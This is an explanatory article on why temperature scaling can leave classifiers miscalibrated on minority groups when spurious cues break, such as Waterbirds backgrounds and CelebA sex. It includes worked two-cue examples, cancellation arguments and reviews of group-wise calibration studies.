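# Average and subgroup calibration when spurious correlations break

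## Calibration overall and within a group

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into kinds of bird. Most neural network classifiers also give each class a probability, which people use to decide which predictions to act on and which to check by hand. A classifier is calibrated if these probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% probability are correct.

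A model can be well calibrated over a whole population but poorly calibrated on part of it. The risk is greatest in cases where a feature that usually goes with the label, such as a water background for seabirds, suggests the wrong label. These may be one case in a hundred, too few to change average calibration much.

### Confidence, calibration and calibration error

A classifier's confidence on an input is the probability it gives to the label it predicts. With two classes, confidence never falls below 50%, because the predicted label is the one with the larger probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, a fraction p of the predictions with confidence p are correct. A classifier is overconfident at confidence p if a smaller fraction of those predictions are correct, and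 underconfident if a larger fraction are.

Nobody can check this condition exactly on a finite sample, since confidence varies continuously and hardly any two cases share a value. The usual way round is to sort held-out cases into bins of similar confidence and to compare, bin by bin, the average confidence with the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by the size of the bins:

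ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the number of cases, nₘ the number in bin m, accₘ the accuracy in that bin and confₘ its average confidence. The table shows each step of the sum for 1,000 invented images and a two-class classifier.

| Confidence bin | Images | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 52 | 52% | 3 | 0.3 |
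| 60–70% | 100 | 65% | 60 | 60% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 136 | 68% | 7 | 1.4 |
| 80–90% | 200 | 85% | 150 | 75% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 90–100% | 400 | 96% | 352 | 88% | 8 | 3.2 |
| All | 1,000 | 82.4% | 750 | 75% | | 7.4 |

The ECE is 7.4 points. The classifier is overconfident in every bin, so the ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. If some bins had been underconfident, the ECE would have been larger than that difference, because taking absolute values keeps errors in one bin from cancelling errors in another. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, and its curve runs below the diagonal wherever the classifier is overconfident. The ECE depends somewhat on the choice of bins and is very noisy when computed on a few dozen cases.

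Errors do cancel within a bin, though. Suppose 40 of the 400 images in the top bin have a misleading background. The classifier gets 8 of those 40 right, which is 20%, and 344 of the other 360, which is about 96%. Its stated confidence of 96% is almost exactly correct for the 360 but 76 points too high for the 40. The gap for the whole bin is 8 points, and the table would look the same if the confidence were slightly too high for all 400 images.

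The group-wise calibration error is the calibration error computed on the members of one group only, with the same bins and formula as the overall error. Comparing the two shows how calibration within the group differs from calibration overall. The worst-group calibration error is the largest group-wise error among the groups examined. Both group measures require a label and a recorded group for every case.

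### Temperature scaling

A neural network classifier computes one real number per class, a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each of them and divides by the total. Temperature scaling inserts one step before the softmax: it divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature. For logits z₁, …, z_K the new probability of class k is

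pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A two-class network with logits of 4 and 1 has a confidence of 95.3% at T = 1, which leaves the logits unchanged. At T = 2 the logits become 2 and 0.5, and the confidence falls to 81.8%. At T = 0.5 the confidence rises to 99.8%. As T grows without limit, all classes approach equal probability.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted label, and so doesn't change accuracy, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) also prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that it is the only recalibration method applying a linear map to the logits that never changes a prediction. Any more flexible linear method can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

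To choose T, one needs a calibration set: labelled cases that played no part in training. The standard procedure picks the T with the smallest average log loss on that set,

L(T) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; T)

where yᵢ is the true label of case xᵢ. Each case thus costs minus the logarithm of the probability that its true label received. For the network with logits 4 and 1, a correct prediction costs 0.05 at T = 1 and a wrong one costs 3.05. At T = 2 the two costs are 0.20 and 1.70. If every case in the calibration set had those logits, T = 2 would give the smaller loss as soon as about one prediction in ten was wrong, and the best T of all would be the one that brought confidence level with accuracy. In a real calibration set the logits vary, and a single T has to strike the balance over all of them at once.

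The best T is easy to find. Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss is a convex function of 1/T, with a single minimum if the calibration set contains at least one misclassified case. If it contains none, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fit pushes every confidence towards 100%. That usually means the calibration set was too small, and a simple guard is to require T to be at least 1. They also show that, at the fitted T, the average log loss on the calibration set equals the average log loss expected if the scaled probabilities were true. This condition applies only to the average over the whole set, so a small group within it can remain badly overconfident.

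Temperature scaling works very well when its assumptions hold. Guo and colleagues measured ECE with 15 bins on a range of image and text classifiers. Temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small pictures in 100 classes, and from 9.2% to 1.9% for a 50-layer network that told 200 bird species apart. On the image tasks, this one-parameter method generally beat methods with many more parameters, some of which overfitted the calibration set. These results depend on Guo and colleagues' explicit assumption that the training, calibration and test data come from the same distribution.

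They attributed the overconfidence to large networks learning to classify nearly all their training cases correctly, after which training can reduce the loss further only by raising confidence. They did not claim to have proved this. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested newer image networks on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, and found them underconfident instead. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an ECE of 9.4%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.6%. Temperature scaling raises confidence for such a network, whereas older ones needed it lowered, so it helps to check the reliability table before assuming the direction of the error.

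### Spurious cues and groups

A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study the problem. They cut birds out of photographs, labelled each one a waterbird or a landbird according to its species, and pasted it onto a new background of ocean, lake or forest. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The background therefore predicts the label well there, although it does not determine whether a bird is a waterbird.

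Sagawa and colleagues then formed one group for each combination of label and cue, four in all. They did the same with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where the task is to tell whether the person has blond hair and the spurious cue is the person's sex. That correlation was already present in the photographs. *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) lists the Waterbirds counts by group, and *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) lists those for CelebA.

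| Dataset | Label | Cue | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land | 3,498 | 467 |
| Waterbirds | landbird | water | 184 | 466 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | water | 1,057 | 133 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird | land | 56 | 133 |
| CelebA | not blond | woman | 71,629 | 8,535 |
| CelebA | not blond | man | 66,874 | 8,276 |
| CelebA | blond | woman | 22,880 | 2,874 |
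| CelebA | blond | man | 1,387 | 182 |

A minority group consists of the rare training cases in which the cue suggests the wrong label. The 4,795 Waterbirds training images include two such groups, 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water. In CelebA the minority group is the 1,387 blond men among 162,770 portraits. Unlike the background in Waterbirds, which is a strong cue for both labels, gender in CelebA strongly predicts hair color only for men. About 98% of the men are not blond, so "not blond" is a very safe guess for a man's portrait. But only 24% of the women are blond, compared with 15% of all the people pictured, so "not blond" is still the better guess for a woman's portrait.

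On Waterbirds, too, a classifier can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on the minority groups. A classifier that looks only at the background and always reports 95% confidence would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%), so its ECE would be almost zero. It would be wrong on all 240 images where the background is misleading, so its calibration error on those images would be 95 percentage points.

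Trained networks show a milder form of this. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) explain in *SAGE* that when most waterbirds appear against water, the network bases its decision mainly on the background and fails when a waterbird appears on land. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss, and doing better on 1% of the images lowers that average only slightly. Sagawa and colleagues trained 50-layer networks this way until they fitted the training data almost perfectly, minority groups included. On new images, average accuracy was 97.3% for Waterbirds and 94.8% for CelebA, but accuracy in the worst group was 60.0% and 41.1%.

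The size of the drop depends heavily on the training recipe. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training on Waterbirds after a single pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Le and colleagues, using their own settings, obtained 74.9% from standard training on the same dataset, and Luo and colleagues obtained 73.2%. Worst-group accuracy was below average accuracy in all of these runs. These results do not include the networks' confidence, but they do limit how high it could be without being overconfident. If 60% of the predictions in a group are correct, any average confidence above 60% in that group is overconfidence.

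Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation and test sets, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images and 11% of the validation images. A random draw of the same size from the training mixture would have contained about 14 of them, not 133. When they report average test accuracy, they weight the groups back to their training proportions. An overall ECE and a fitted temperature need the same care, because both depend on the mixture of groups in the sample. The CelebA validation set keeps the natural skew, with 182 blond men among 19,867 portraits.

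### An example with two cues

It is hard to say how confident a model should be about a real photograph, because nobody knows how much each feature reveals about the label. An invented problem with exactly two cues avoids this difficulty. Each image shows either a waterbird or a landbird, with the two classes equally common, and the cues are the bird's shape and the background. For either class, the shape indicates the correct label 90% of the time and the background 95% of the time. The 95% matches the Waterbirds training set.

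Within each label, the two cues are wrong independently of each other. Among waterbirds, a misleading background makes a misleading shape neither more nor less likely. This rules out cases such as fog that hides both the bird and the shoreline. Independence also means the share of images with each combination of cues is a product, so both cues are right in 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 of images.

| Shape | Background | Share of images | In 1,000 images | Do the cues agree? |
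|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.5% | 855 | yes |
| right | wrong | 4.5% | 45 | no |
| wrong | right | 9.5% | 95 | no |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5% | 5 | yes |

The background is the spurious cue, and the minority group is the 5% of images in which it points to the wrong label. In 1,000 images, that group contains 45 in which the shape is right and 5 in which both cues are wrong. The cues conflict in a different set of 140 images, made up of those 45 and the 95 in which the background is right and the shape is wrong. Anyone who can read both cues can recognise a conflict from the image alone, but membership of the minority group depends on the true label, which is unknown when the classifier has to answer. The shape remains 90% accurate wherever people take the photographs, while the background is 95% accurate only where birds and backgrounds go together as they did in training.

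## What temperature scaling leaves wrong

Temperature scaling fits one number to an average over the calibration set, so it changes nothing when a classifier's overconfidence on some images cancels its underconfidence on others. In the two-cue example, the background-only classifier follows the background and always gives 95% confidence. Its ECE is zero and its fitted temperature is 1, but it is 27 points overconfident on the images whose cues conflict.

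### How group errors cancel

The signed gap of a group is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence. If group g makes up a share w_g of all cases and has a signed gap d_g, then

average confidence − accuracy = Σ_g w_g · d_g

because the overall confidence and the overall accuracy are both averages that weight each group by its size. The table applies this to the background-only classifier and splits the same images in three ways.

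| Images | Share | Confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap (points) | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues agree | 86% | 95% | 99.4% | −4.4 | −3.8 |
| Cues conflict | 14% | 95% | 67.9% | +27.1 | +3.8 |
| Background right | 95% | 95% | 100% | −5.0 | −4.75 |
| Background misleading | 5% | 95% | 0% | +95.0 | +4.75 |
| Water background | 50% | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Land background | 50% | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |

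The classifier gets 95 of the 140 conflicting images right, an accuracy of 67.9%. Despite these gaps, it is perfectly calibrated on both water and land, so someone who suspected the background and checked calibration on each one separately would find nothing wrong.

In the same sum, a small error on the majority can cancel a large error on a minority. If a model is 50 points overconfident on a group that makes up 1% of the cases, it needs to be underconfident by only about half a point on the other 99% for the overall gap to vanish.

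Because groups can offset one another inside a confidence bin as well, the overall ECE can be smaller than the weighted average of the group-wise errors but never larger:

ECE ≤ Σ_g w_g · ECE_g

where ECE_g is the group-wise calibration error with the same bins. The two sides are equal only if no bin holds groups with gaps of opposite sign. *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) proves a version of this for groups that differ in proximity, meaning how close a case lies to its neighbours in the data, and names it the cancellation effect. Its example has an ECE of 0 and a group-aware error of 0.2. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) reproduces the effect in artificial data made of clusters, some overconfident and some underconfident. The reliability diagram for all the data looks nearly perfect, and only the diagrams for individual clusters reveal the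 errors.

### One temperature for opposite errors

With two classes, if the larger logit exceeds the smaller by z, the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T)). The background-only classifier always has z = 2.94, which gives 95% confidence at T = 1. Its confidence should be 67.9% where the cues conflict, which requires T = 3.94, and 99.4% where they agree, which requires T = 0.57.

Temperature scaling leaves the classifier unchanged because T = 1 gives the smallest average loss. Overall ECE is then 0, but the classifier is 27 points overconfident on the 140 conflicting images. Raising T to 3.94 calibrates it on those images but makes it 32 points underconfident on the other 860, and overall ECE rises to 27 points. Lowering T to 0.57 raises overall ECE to only 4.4 points, but overconfidence on the conflicting images grows to 32 points.

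No temperature can calibrate the classifier on images with misleading backgrounds. It gets all of these images wrong, and its confidence with two classes is never below 50%, so it is always at least 50 points overconfident on them.

For any classifier, temperature scaling gives two images with the same logits the same confidence. If one kind of image with those logits is classified correctly 99% of the time and another kind 68% of the time, no rule that uses only the logits can calibrate both. A classifier that used both cues could make the same predictions as the background-only classifier but report 99.4% confidence when the cues agree and 67.9% when they conflict. The background-only classifier doesn't use shape, and rescaling its logits can't recover that information. Separate temperatures for agreeing and conflicting images would correct both sets, but using them requires identifying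 those sets first.

Real networks can also be overconfident on some images and underconfident on others. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) grouped images by how far the top class led the runner-up. A 50-layer network on CIFAR-100 was overconfident overall but underconfident on the images with a large lead. Temperature scaling would lower all of its confidences, making it even more underconfident on those images. These groups are easier to find than a minority group defined by a spurious cue because they come from the network's own outputs.

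### The fitted temperature depends on the calibration set

Temperature scaling minimises a loss that is a weighted sum over groups, L(T) = Σ_g w_g L_g(T), where w_g is group g's share of the calibration set. Each group's loss is convex in 1/T, so the fitted 1/T lies between the smallest and largest of the groups' own best values. Where it lies depends on the shares, and a group with a 1% share hardly moves it.

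For the background-only classifier, all images have the same logits, so the best T simply brings confidence level with accuracy on the calibration set.

| Share of images with a misleading background in the calibration set | Fitted T | Confidence after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 95% |
| 10% | 1.34 | 90% |
| 20% | 2.12 | 80% |
| 30% | 3.48 | 70% |
| 50% | no finite value | 50% |

The last row is close to Waterbirds, where the background misleads in 5% of the training images but in 599 of the 1,199 validation images. For the background-only classifier, fitting T on the training mixture would give 1.00. Fitting it on the validation set would give about 1,765, and the classifier would then have 50% confidence in every prediction. On new images in the training proportions, it would be 45 points underconfident. A network that also uses the shape would show a smaller shift in the same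 direction.

This matters in practice because researchers often take the calibration set from the validation images. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, for example, used half of the validation set to fit its repair method. One can fit a temperature for the training proportions by weighting the groups as Sagawa and colleagues did for average accuracy, so that each waterbird on land in the validation set counts for about a tenth of an image. This requires a group label for every image, and the temperature is right only if the groups appear in the same proportions in deployment as in training.

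It also matters whether the fitted temperature is above or below 1. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures for two networks on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, and applied them to MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a different hospital. Both networks were underconfident on CheXpert, and the fitted temperatures were between 0.75 and 0.82. On MIMIC-CXR, the ECE did not improve consistently. Confidence on wrong predictions rose systematically, because a temperature below 1 raises confidence on every prediction, right or wrong. Whether raising confidence helps depends on how often the network is right, which changed between the hospitals.

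### Measurements group by group

Temperature scaling is the most widely deployed method for recalibrating neural networks after training, according to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026). But few studies seem to have measured per-group ECE before and after temperature scaling on data with a known spurious cue. The large improvements that Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 are of historical interest here, because they measured overall ECE on test data from the training distribution.

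The closest match is *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026), which studies online comments. Its subgroups are comments that mention an identity, such as "muslim" or "female", which a classifier can mistake for toxic even when they are harmless. The paper compares standard training, reweighted training, which gives some comments extra weight, and Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with larger errors. The fitted temperature was 1.0 for all three models, so scaling left every ECE unchanged. The model from standard training was already calibrated overall. The reweighted model's miscalibration was concentrated in the identity subgroups, where a single temperature could not correct it.

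Group DRO's ECE stayed at 13.4 points with a fitted T of 1.0. That can happen because the fit minimises log loss rather than ECE, and errors at different confidence levels may require opposite changes to T. The same T for three such different models is still surprising, so it would be worth checking how finely the study searched for it.

Graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph using each node's own features and those of its neighbours, provide clearer evidence. In *Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured ECE over all nodes and over the quarter of nodes with the most connections. They compared an uncalibrated network, four existing recalibration methods and their own method, AdvCali, which searches for miscalibrated groups during fitting. The existing methods are more flexible than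 temperature scaling because they predict a temperature for each node, but they fit those temperatures to the average loss. The table gives the results on Pubmed, a citation network of scientific papers.

| Recalibration method | ECE, all nodes (points) | ECE, best-connected quarter (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97 | 1.60 |
| CaGCN | 1.14 | 3.04 |
| SimCali | 1.14 | 3.57 |
| DCGC | 1.18 | 3.84 |
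| GATS | 1.22 | 4.44 |
| AdvCali | 1.10 | 2.57 |

Every method cut the overall calibration error by about three quarters but made calibration worse on the well-connected nodes. The reliability diagrams show that the network was underconfident over the whole graph but overconfident on its well-connected nodes at high confidence, and the methods raised confidence on both. Ordinary temperature scaling reduced the overall ECE to 1.30, but Wang and colleagues don't report its ECE by group. It probably also made calibration worse on the well-connected nodes, because a temperature that raises confidence for an underconfident majority raises it for everyone.

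Pubmed is the most striking of the eight datasets. On three others, Photo, Computer and CoraFull, all four existing methods also increased the error on well-connected nodes, though some increases were smaller than the variation between runs. On Citeseer and CS all four reduced it, and on Cora and Physics the results were mixed. AdvCali did better than the existing methods on Pubmed, but its error on well-connected nodes was still higher than with no recalibration. The number of connections is not a spurious cue, so these results support the mechanism but don't show how large the damage would be on a dataset like Waterbirds.

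### Overall ECE and worst-group accuracy

When group-wise ECE is missing, the next best check is whether overall ECE tracks worst-group accuracy. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets, using more than 10,000 trained models. It reports ECE only for whole test sets, and none of the methods is a recalibration method. Its appendix describes a clear negative correlation between ECE and worst-group accuracy and calls it a trade-off. Since lower ECE is better, a negative correlation would mean that calibration and worst-group accuracy improve together.

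The results in their tables are mixed. The figures below come from the setting where group labels were available and the researchers picked each method's best model by its worst-group accuracy on the test set, so the accuracies are optimistic. Reweighting gives rare groups more weight in training. DFR trains a network in the standard way and then retrains only its last layer on data with groups of equal size.

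| Dataset | Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Overall ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 69.1% | 12.9 |
| Waterbirds | Reweighting | 86.9% | 7.0 |
| Waterbirds | DFR | 91.0% | 7.1 |
| CelebA | Standard | 62.6% | 3.3 |
| CelebA | Reweighting | 89.7% | 7.9 |
| CelebA | DFR | 90.4% | 8.9 |

The methods that helped the worst group lowered the ECE on Waterbirds but raised it on CelebA, likely because the two test sets mix the groups differently. The Waterbirds test set is evenly split, so minority groups weigh heavily in the overall ECE, and a method that does better on them lowers it. CelebA's test set keeps the natural skew and has very few blond men. A network that has learned to treat blond men as common gives probabilities that suit a population with many of them, which raises its ECE on this test set. The overall ECE thus partly measures how well the mix of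 groups in training matches the mix in the test set.

The benchmark also contains a real version of the background-only classifier. In CXRMultisite, a collection of chest X-rays, the label is pneumonia and the spurious cue is the hospital that took the image. Standard training reached 98.3% accuracy with an ECE of 0.3 points, but its worst-group accuracy was 0%. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on sick and healthy patients, was 50.0%, so the network must have labelled practically every patient healthy. Like the background-only classifier, it was at least 50 points overconfident on a group it always got wrong, despite its low overall ECE.

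Choosing models by ECE does particularly badly. Yang and colleagues tested 14 criteria for deciding when to stop training without group labels, and compared the resulting worst-group accuracy with the best achievable. Stopping at the lowest overall ECE gave an average gap of 17.9 points, the largest of all 14. The average gap was 10.2 points when stopping at the highest overall accuracy and 2.4 points when stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst class. The gaps varied a lot from model to model, but ECE's poor result is not surprising, because a classifier can have a low ECE while being wrong often, as long as its confidence is low too.

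### Shortcut use in language models

A stronger claim is that good calibration is itself a warning sign. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) fine-tuned five language models (ALBERT, BART, BERT, DeBERTa and RoBERTa) on eight text classification tasks and concluded that the better calibrated models tended to rely more on shortcuts.

They measured shortcut use through tokens, the words and word pieces that a language model reads. For each prediction, they estimated how much each token contributed and kept the top three. They also ranked tokens by how strongly each one is associated with each label in the dataset. A prediction counted as a shortcut if its top three tokens were among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label.

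Bihani and Rayz's figures do not support their conclusion that better calibrated models use more shortcuts. If it were true, ECE would correlate negatively with the share of shortcut predictions. Across the five models, the correlation is negative on three tasks, from −0.31 to −0.74, and positive on four, from 0.21 to 0.40. On the eighth, AG News, all five models have the same ECE, so the correlation is undefined. With five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none does. Averaged over the eight tasks, the share of shortcut predictions is 80.4% for RoBERTa and 82.8% for DeBERTa, although Bihani and Rayz describe RoBERTa as a heavy user of shortcuts and DeBERTa as a light one.

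One problem is that the conclusion rests on a ratio, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy on the task) divided by the share of shortcut predictions. A low ratio is meant to indicate reliance on shortcuts, but poor performance on the task also lowers it. On irony detection, BERT used shortcuts least of the five models, in 72% of its predictions, and DeBERTa used them most, in 86%. BERT's ratio is still lower, 0.55 against 0.75, because its F1 score was only about 39 and DeBERTa's was about 65. BERT also had the lower ECE, 15 points against 35, so this task supports the claim if reliance is measured by the ratio but counts against it if reliance is measured by the share of shortcut predictions.

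One weakness of the token measure is that a token may correlate with a label for good reasons. Bihani and Rayz list "awesome" as a shortcut to a positive review, but acknowledge that some of the words they flag can be genuine cues. The background in a bird photo, by contrast, has no bearing on the bird's species.

The evidence supports a weaker claim, that a low ECE does not rule out heavy use of shortcuts. On AG News, a task of sorting news stories by topic, all five models had an ECE of 1 point, but between 92% and 97% of their predictions were shortcuts by this measure.

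## Choosing the groups to check

There are several ways to group inputs when checking a classifier that may rely on a spurious cue. Inputs in an attribute group share one feature, such as a land background. Inputs in a label-and-attribute group also share a true label, as with waterbirds on land. A conflict group contains the inputs whose cues point to different labels, such as a duck-shaped bird in front of a forest.

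Most research on spurious cues uses label-and-attribute groups. Sagawa and colleagues used them for Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious cue in MultiNLI is a negation word such as "never", which is common in contradictions. Three labels and two values of the cue make six groups. The smallest group, in which the second sentence contains a negation word but still follows from the first, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

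### Groups that depend on the label

In the two-cue example, the best possible predictor chooses the class that the background suggests and uses the shape to set its confidence, which is 99.4% when the cues agree and 67.9% when they conflict.

| Group | Share of images | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Can one tell membership from the cues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land background | 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 0 | yes |
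| Cues conflict | 14% | 67.9% | 67.9% | 0 | yes |
| Background misleads | 5% | 71.0% | 0% | +71.0 | no |
| Waterbirds on land | 2.5% | 71.0% | 0% | +71.0 | no |

Of 1,000 images, 50 have a misleading background. The predictor gets all 50 wrong, with 67.9% confidence on 45 of them and 99.4% on the other 5, so its average confidence is 71 points higher than its accuracy. Yet no predictor that sees only these two cues gives better probabilities. The gap comes from selecting images by whether the background turned out to be wrong, which nobody can know from the cues.

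A predictor that reports the true probabilities is calibrated on every group that depends only on the input, because the expected share of waterbirds in any set of images equals the average of their true probabilities of being waterbirds. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, by Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), points out that this fails once groups may depend on the label. For example, a predictor calibrated on the group of all waterbirds must give every member a 100% probability of being a waterbird, and one calibrated on the group of all landbirds must give every member 0%. Only a predictor that never makes a mistake can be calibrated on both groups, and no such predictor exists if the input leaves any doubt about the label.

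A less demanding group, such as all images with misleading backgrounds, allows a calibrated predictor. A classifier that looks only at the shape and always reports 90% confidence is right on 45 of those 50 images, which matches its confidence. More generally, Wu and colleagues consider groups that reweight the training data to resemble other environments, and prove that calibration on all of them amounts to relying on features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. In the example, that means ignoring the background, which lowers accuracy from 95% to 90% as long as the background remains a good cue.

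Judging predictions only on cases with a certain outcome can also reward bad predictors. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) reports a simulation of 10,000 observations that compared an ideal forecast with one that was always 2.5 units too high. The mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecast and 6.96 for the biased one. On the largest 5% of the observations, however, the biased forecast had the lower error, at 1.61 against 2.12. The paper recommends sorting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. In the bird example, a classifier that always contradicts the background gets every image in the minority group right and 95% of all images wrong.

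Label-and-attribute groups are still useful for measuring harm. Someone who photographs ducks in forests will want to know how often the classifier gets those photos wrong, even if no better classifier is possible. But a group's calibration gap needs to be compared with the gap the best predictor would have. When the background misleads, the background-only classifier is 95 points overconfident, and the best predictor using both cues would still be 71 points overconfident.

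### When the image settles the label

One objection is that real photographs are much clearer than the two cues. A person who sees a duck knows it is a duck, whatever the background. If the image determines the label, it also determines whether the bird is a waterbird on land, so membership in that group depends only on the input after all. The perfect predictor is then 100% confident, always right and calibrated on every group.

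The objection is correct in the limit, but the gap closes slowly. The table shows the best predictor that uses both cues as the shape becomes more reliable, while the background stays right 95% of the time.

| Reliability of the shape | Confidence when the background misleads | Accuracy when the background misleads | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71.0% | 0% | +71.0 |
| 97% | 64.1% | 97% | −32.9 |
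| 99% | 84.1% | 99% | −14.9 |
| 99.9% | 98.1% | 99.9% | −1.8 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Once the shape is more reliable than the background, the best predictor follows the shape, and the gap changes sign. A 99% reliable shape is right in 84% of all conflicts, so 84% is the correct confidence for a conflict. But when the background misleads, the shape is right 99% of the time. Raising the confidence to 99% for every conflict would make the predictor overconfident on conflicts as a whole.

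Sorting images into groups such as waterbirds on land requires identifying the bird, even when the image is perfectly clear. A method that could do this reliably could classify the birds itself, leaving little to calibrate. For tasks such as finding pneumonia on an X-ray, the image often isn't enough to determine the label.

### Where group labels come from

Waterbirds needs no annotation, because Sagawa and colleagues chose the backgrounds themselves, and CelebA comes with 40 yes-or-no attributes for every portrait. But in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) note that group labels are rarely available in practice and that annotating images by hand is often infeasible. They also tried to generate labels automatically with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions behind each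 prediction. It struggled with complex features and very small groups, though their test was hard, with 800 training images and only 8 in each minority group.

Metadata, such as hospital, scanner or patient sex, is easier to get but often incomplete. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) points out that privacy rules restrict access to some attributes and that others were never collected because they seemed unnecessary.

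Another option is to label a small sample by hand and train a model to predict the attribute for the rest. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, trained such a predictor on labelled and unlabelled images, using its confident guesses as labels for the unlabelled ones. They set a separate confidence threshold for each group because the predictor becomes confident about majority-group images sooner, and those images would otherwise make up most of the guessed labels. They then used the predicted groups for Group DRO. With 993 CelebA portraits labelled by sex, worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 88.5% for Group DRO with every training and validation portrait labelled.

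Building a conflict group requires knowing which label the background suggests and which label the shape suggests. A second model trained on images with the background masked out would predict the label from the shape independently of the background. The classifier's own answer is a poor substitute, because a classifier that relies on the background will rarely disagree with the label the background suggests, and the group would be almost empty when it matters most.

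### How detector errors dilute a group

Suppose a detector looks for the 5% of images whose background misleads, with a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of those images) and a specificity of 90% (it leaves 90% of the others unflagged). In 1,000 images, it flags 45 of the 50 minority images and 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 flagged images, or 32%, belong to the minority group. The background-only classifier is 95 points overconfident on those 45 and 5 points underconfident on the other 95, so the gap in the flagged set is

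0.321 × 95 − 0.679 × 5 = 27 points

This equals the gap on images with conflicting cues, because a conflict is such a detector in this example. The shape is right 90% of the time, so it contradicts the background in 90% of the images where the background is misleading and in 10% of the rest.

For a rare group, specificity matters much more than sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Images flagged in 10,000 | Share truly in the minority group | Apparent gap (points) |
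|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1,400 | 32% | 27 |
| 99% | 90% | 1,445 | 34% | 29 |
| 60% | 99% | 395 | 76% | 71 |
| 90% | 99% | 545 | 83% | 78 |

Nam and colleagues' predictor shows the same effect. They report how often it correctly identified sex on CelebA, separately for blond men and blond women. Applying those rates to the 1,387 blond men and 22,880 blond women in the training set gives the mix of men and women it would label as blond men.

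| Portraits labelled by sex | Confidence threshold | Blond men found | Blond women mistaken for men | Share of men in the predicted group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the validation set | one for all groups | 940 | 366 | 72% |
| 5% of the validation set | one per group | 1,050 | 1,670 | 39% |
| 10% of the validation set | one for all groups | 1,060 | 275 | 79% |
| 10% of the validation set | one per group | 1,160 | 1,121 | 51% |

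Separate thresholds found more of the blond men, but blond men made up a much smaller share of the predicted group. That can be a good trade-off for training. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a detector that flagged about twice as many Waterbirds images as the minority groups contain. Retraining with extra weight on the flagged images still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8% in a single run. The proposed explanation is that extra weight on a majority image does little harm if the classifier already gets it right. When measuring calibration, however, those majority images are a serious problem because they pull the average gap towards their own.

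Correcting for the dilution requires assuming that, within each group, the detector's errors are independent of the classifier's. If the detector's error rates are known, the gaps in the flagged and unflagged sets give two equations for the two groups' unknown gaps. For the background-only classifier, the solution is +95 and −5, which is correct. For the best predictor from both cues, the gap is zero in both sets, so the solution is zero for both groups, but the true gaps are +71 and −4. The assumption fails for this predictor because it and the detector both use the shape, and it is likely to fail whenever the same blurry or unusual images confuse both models.

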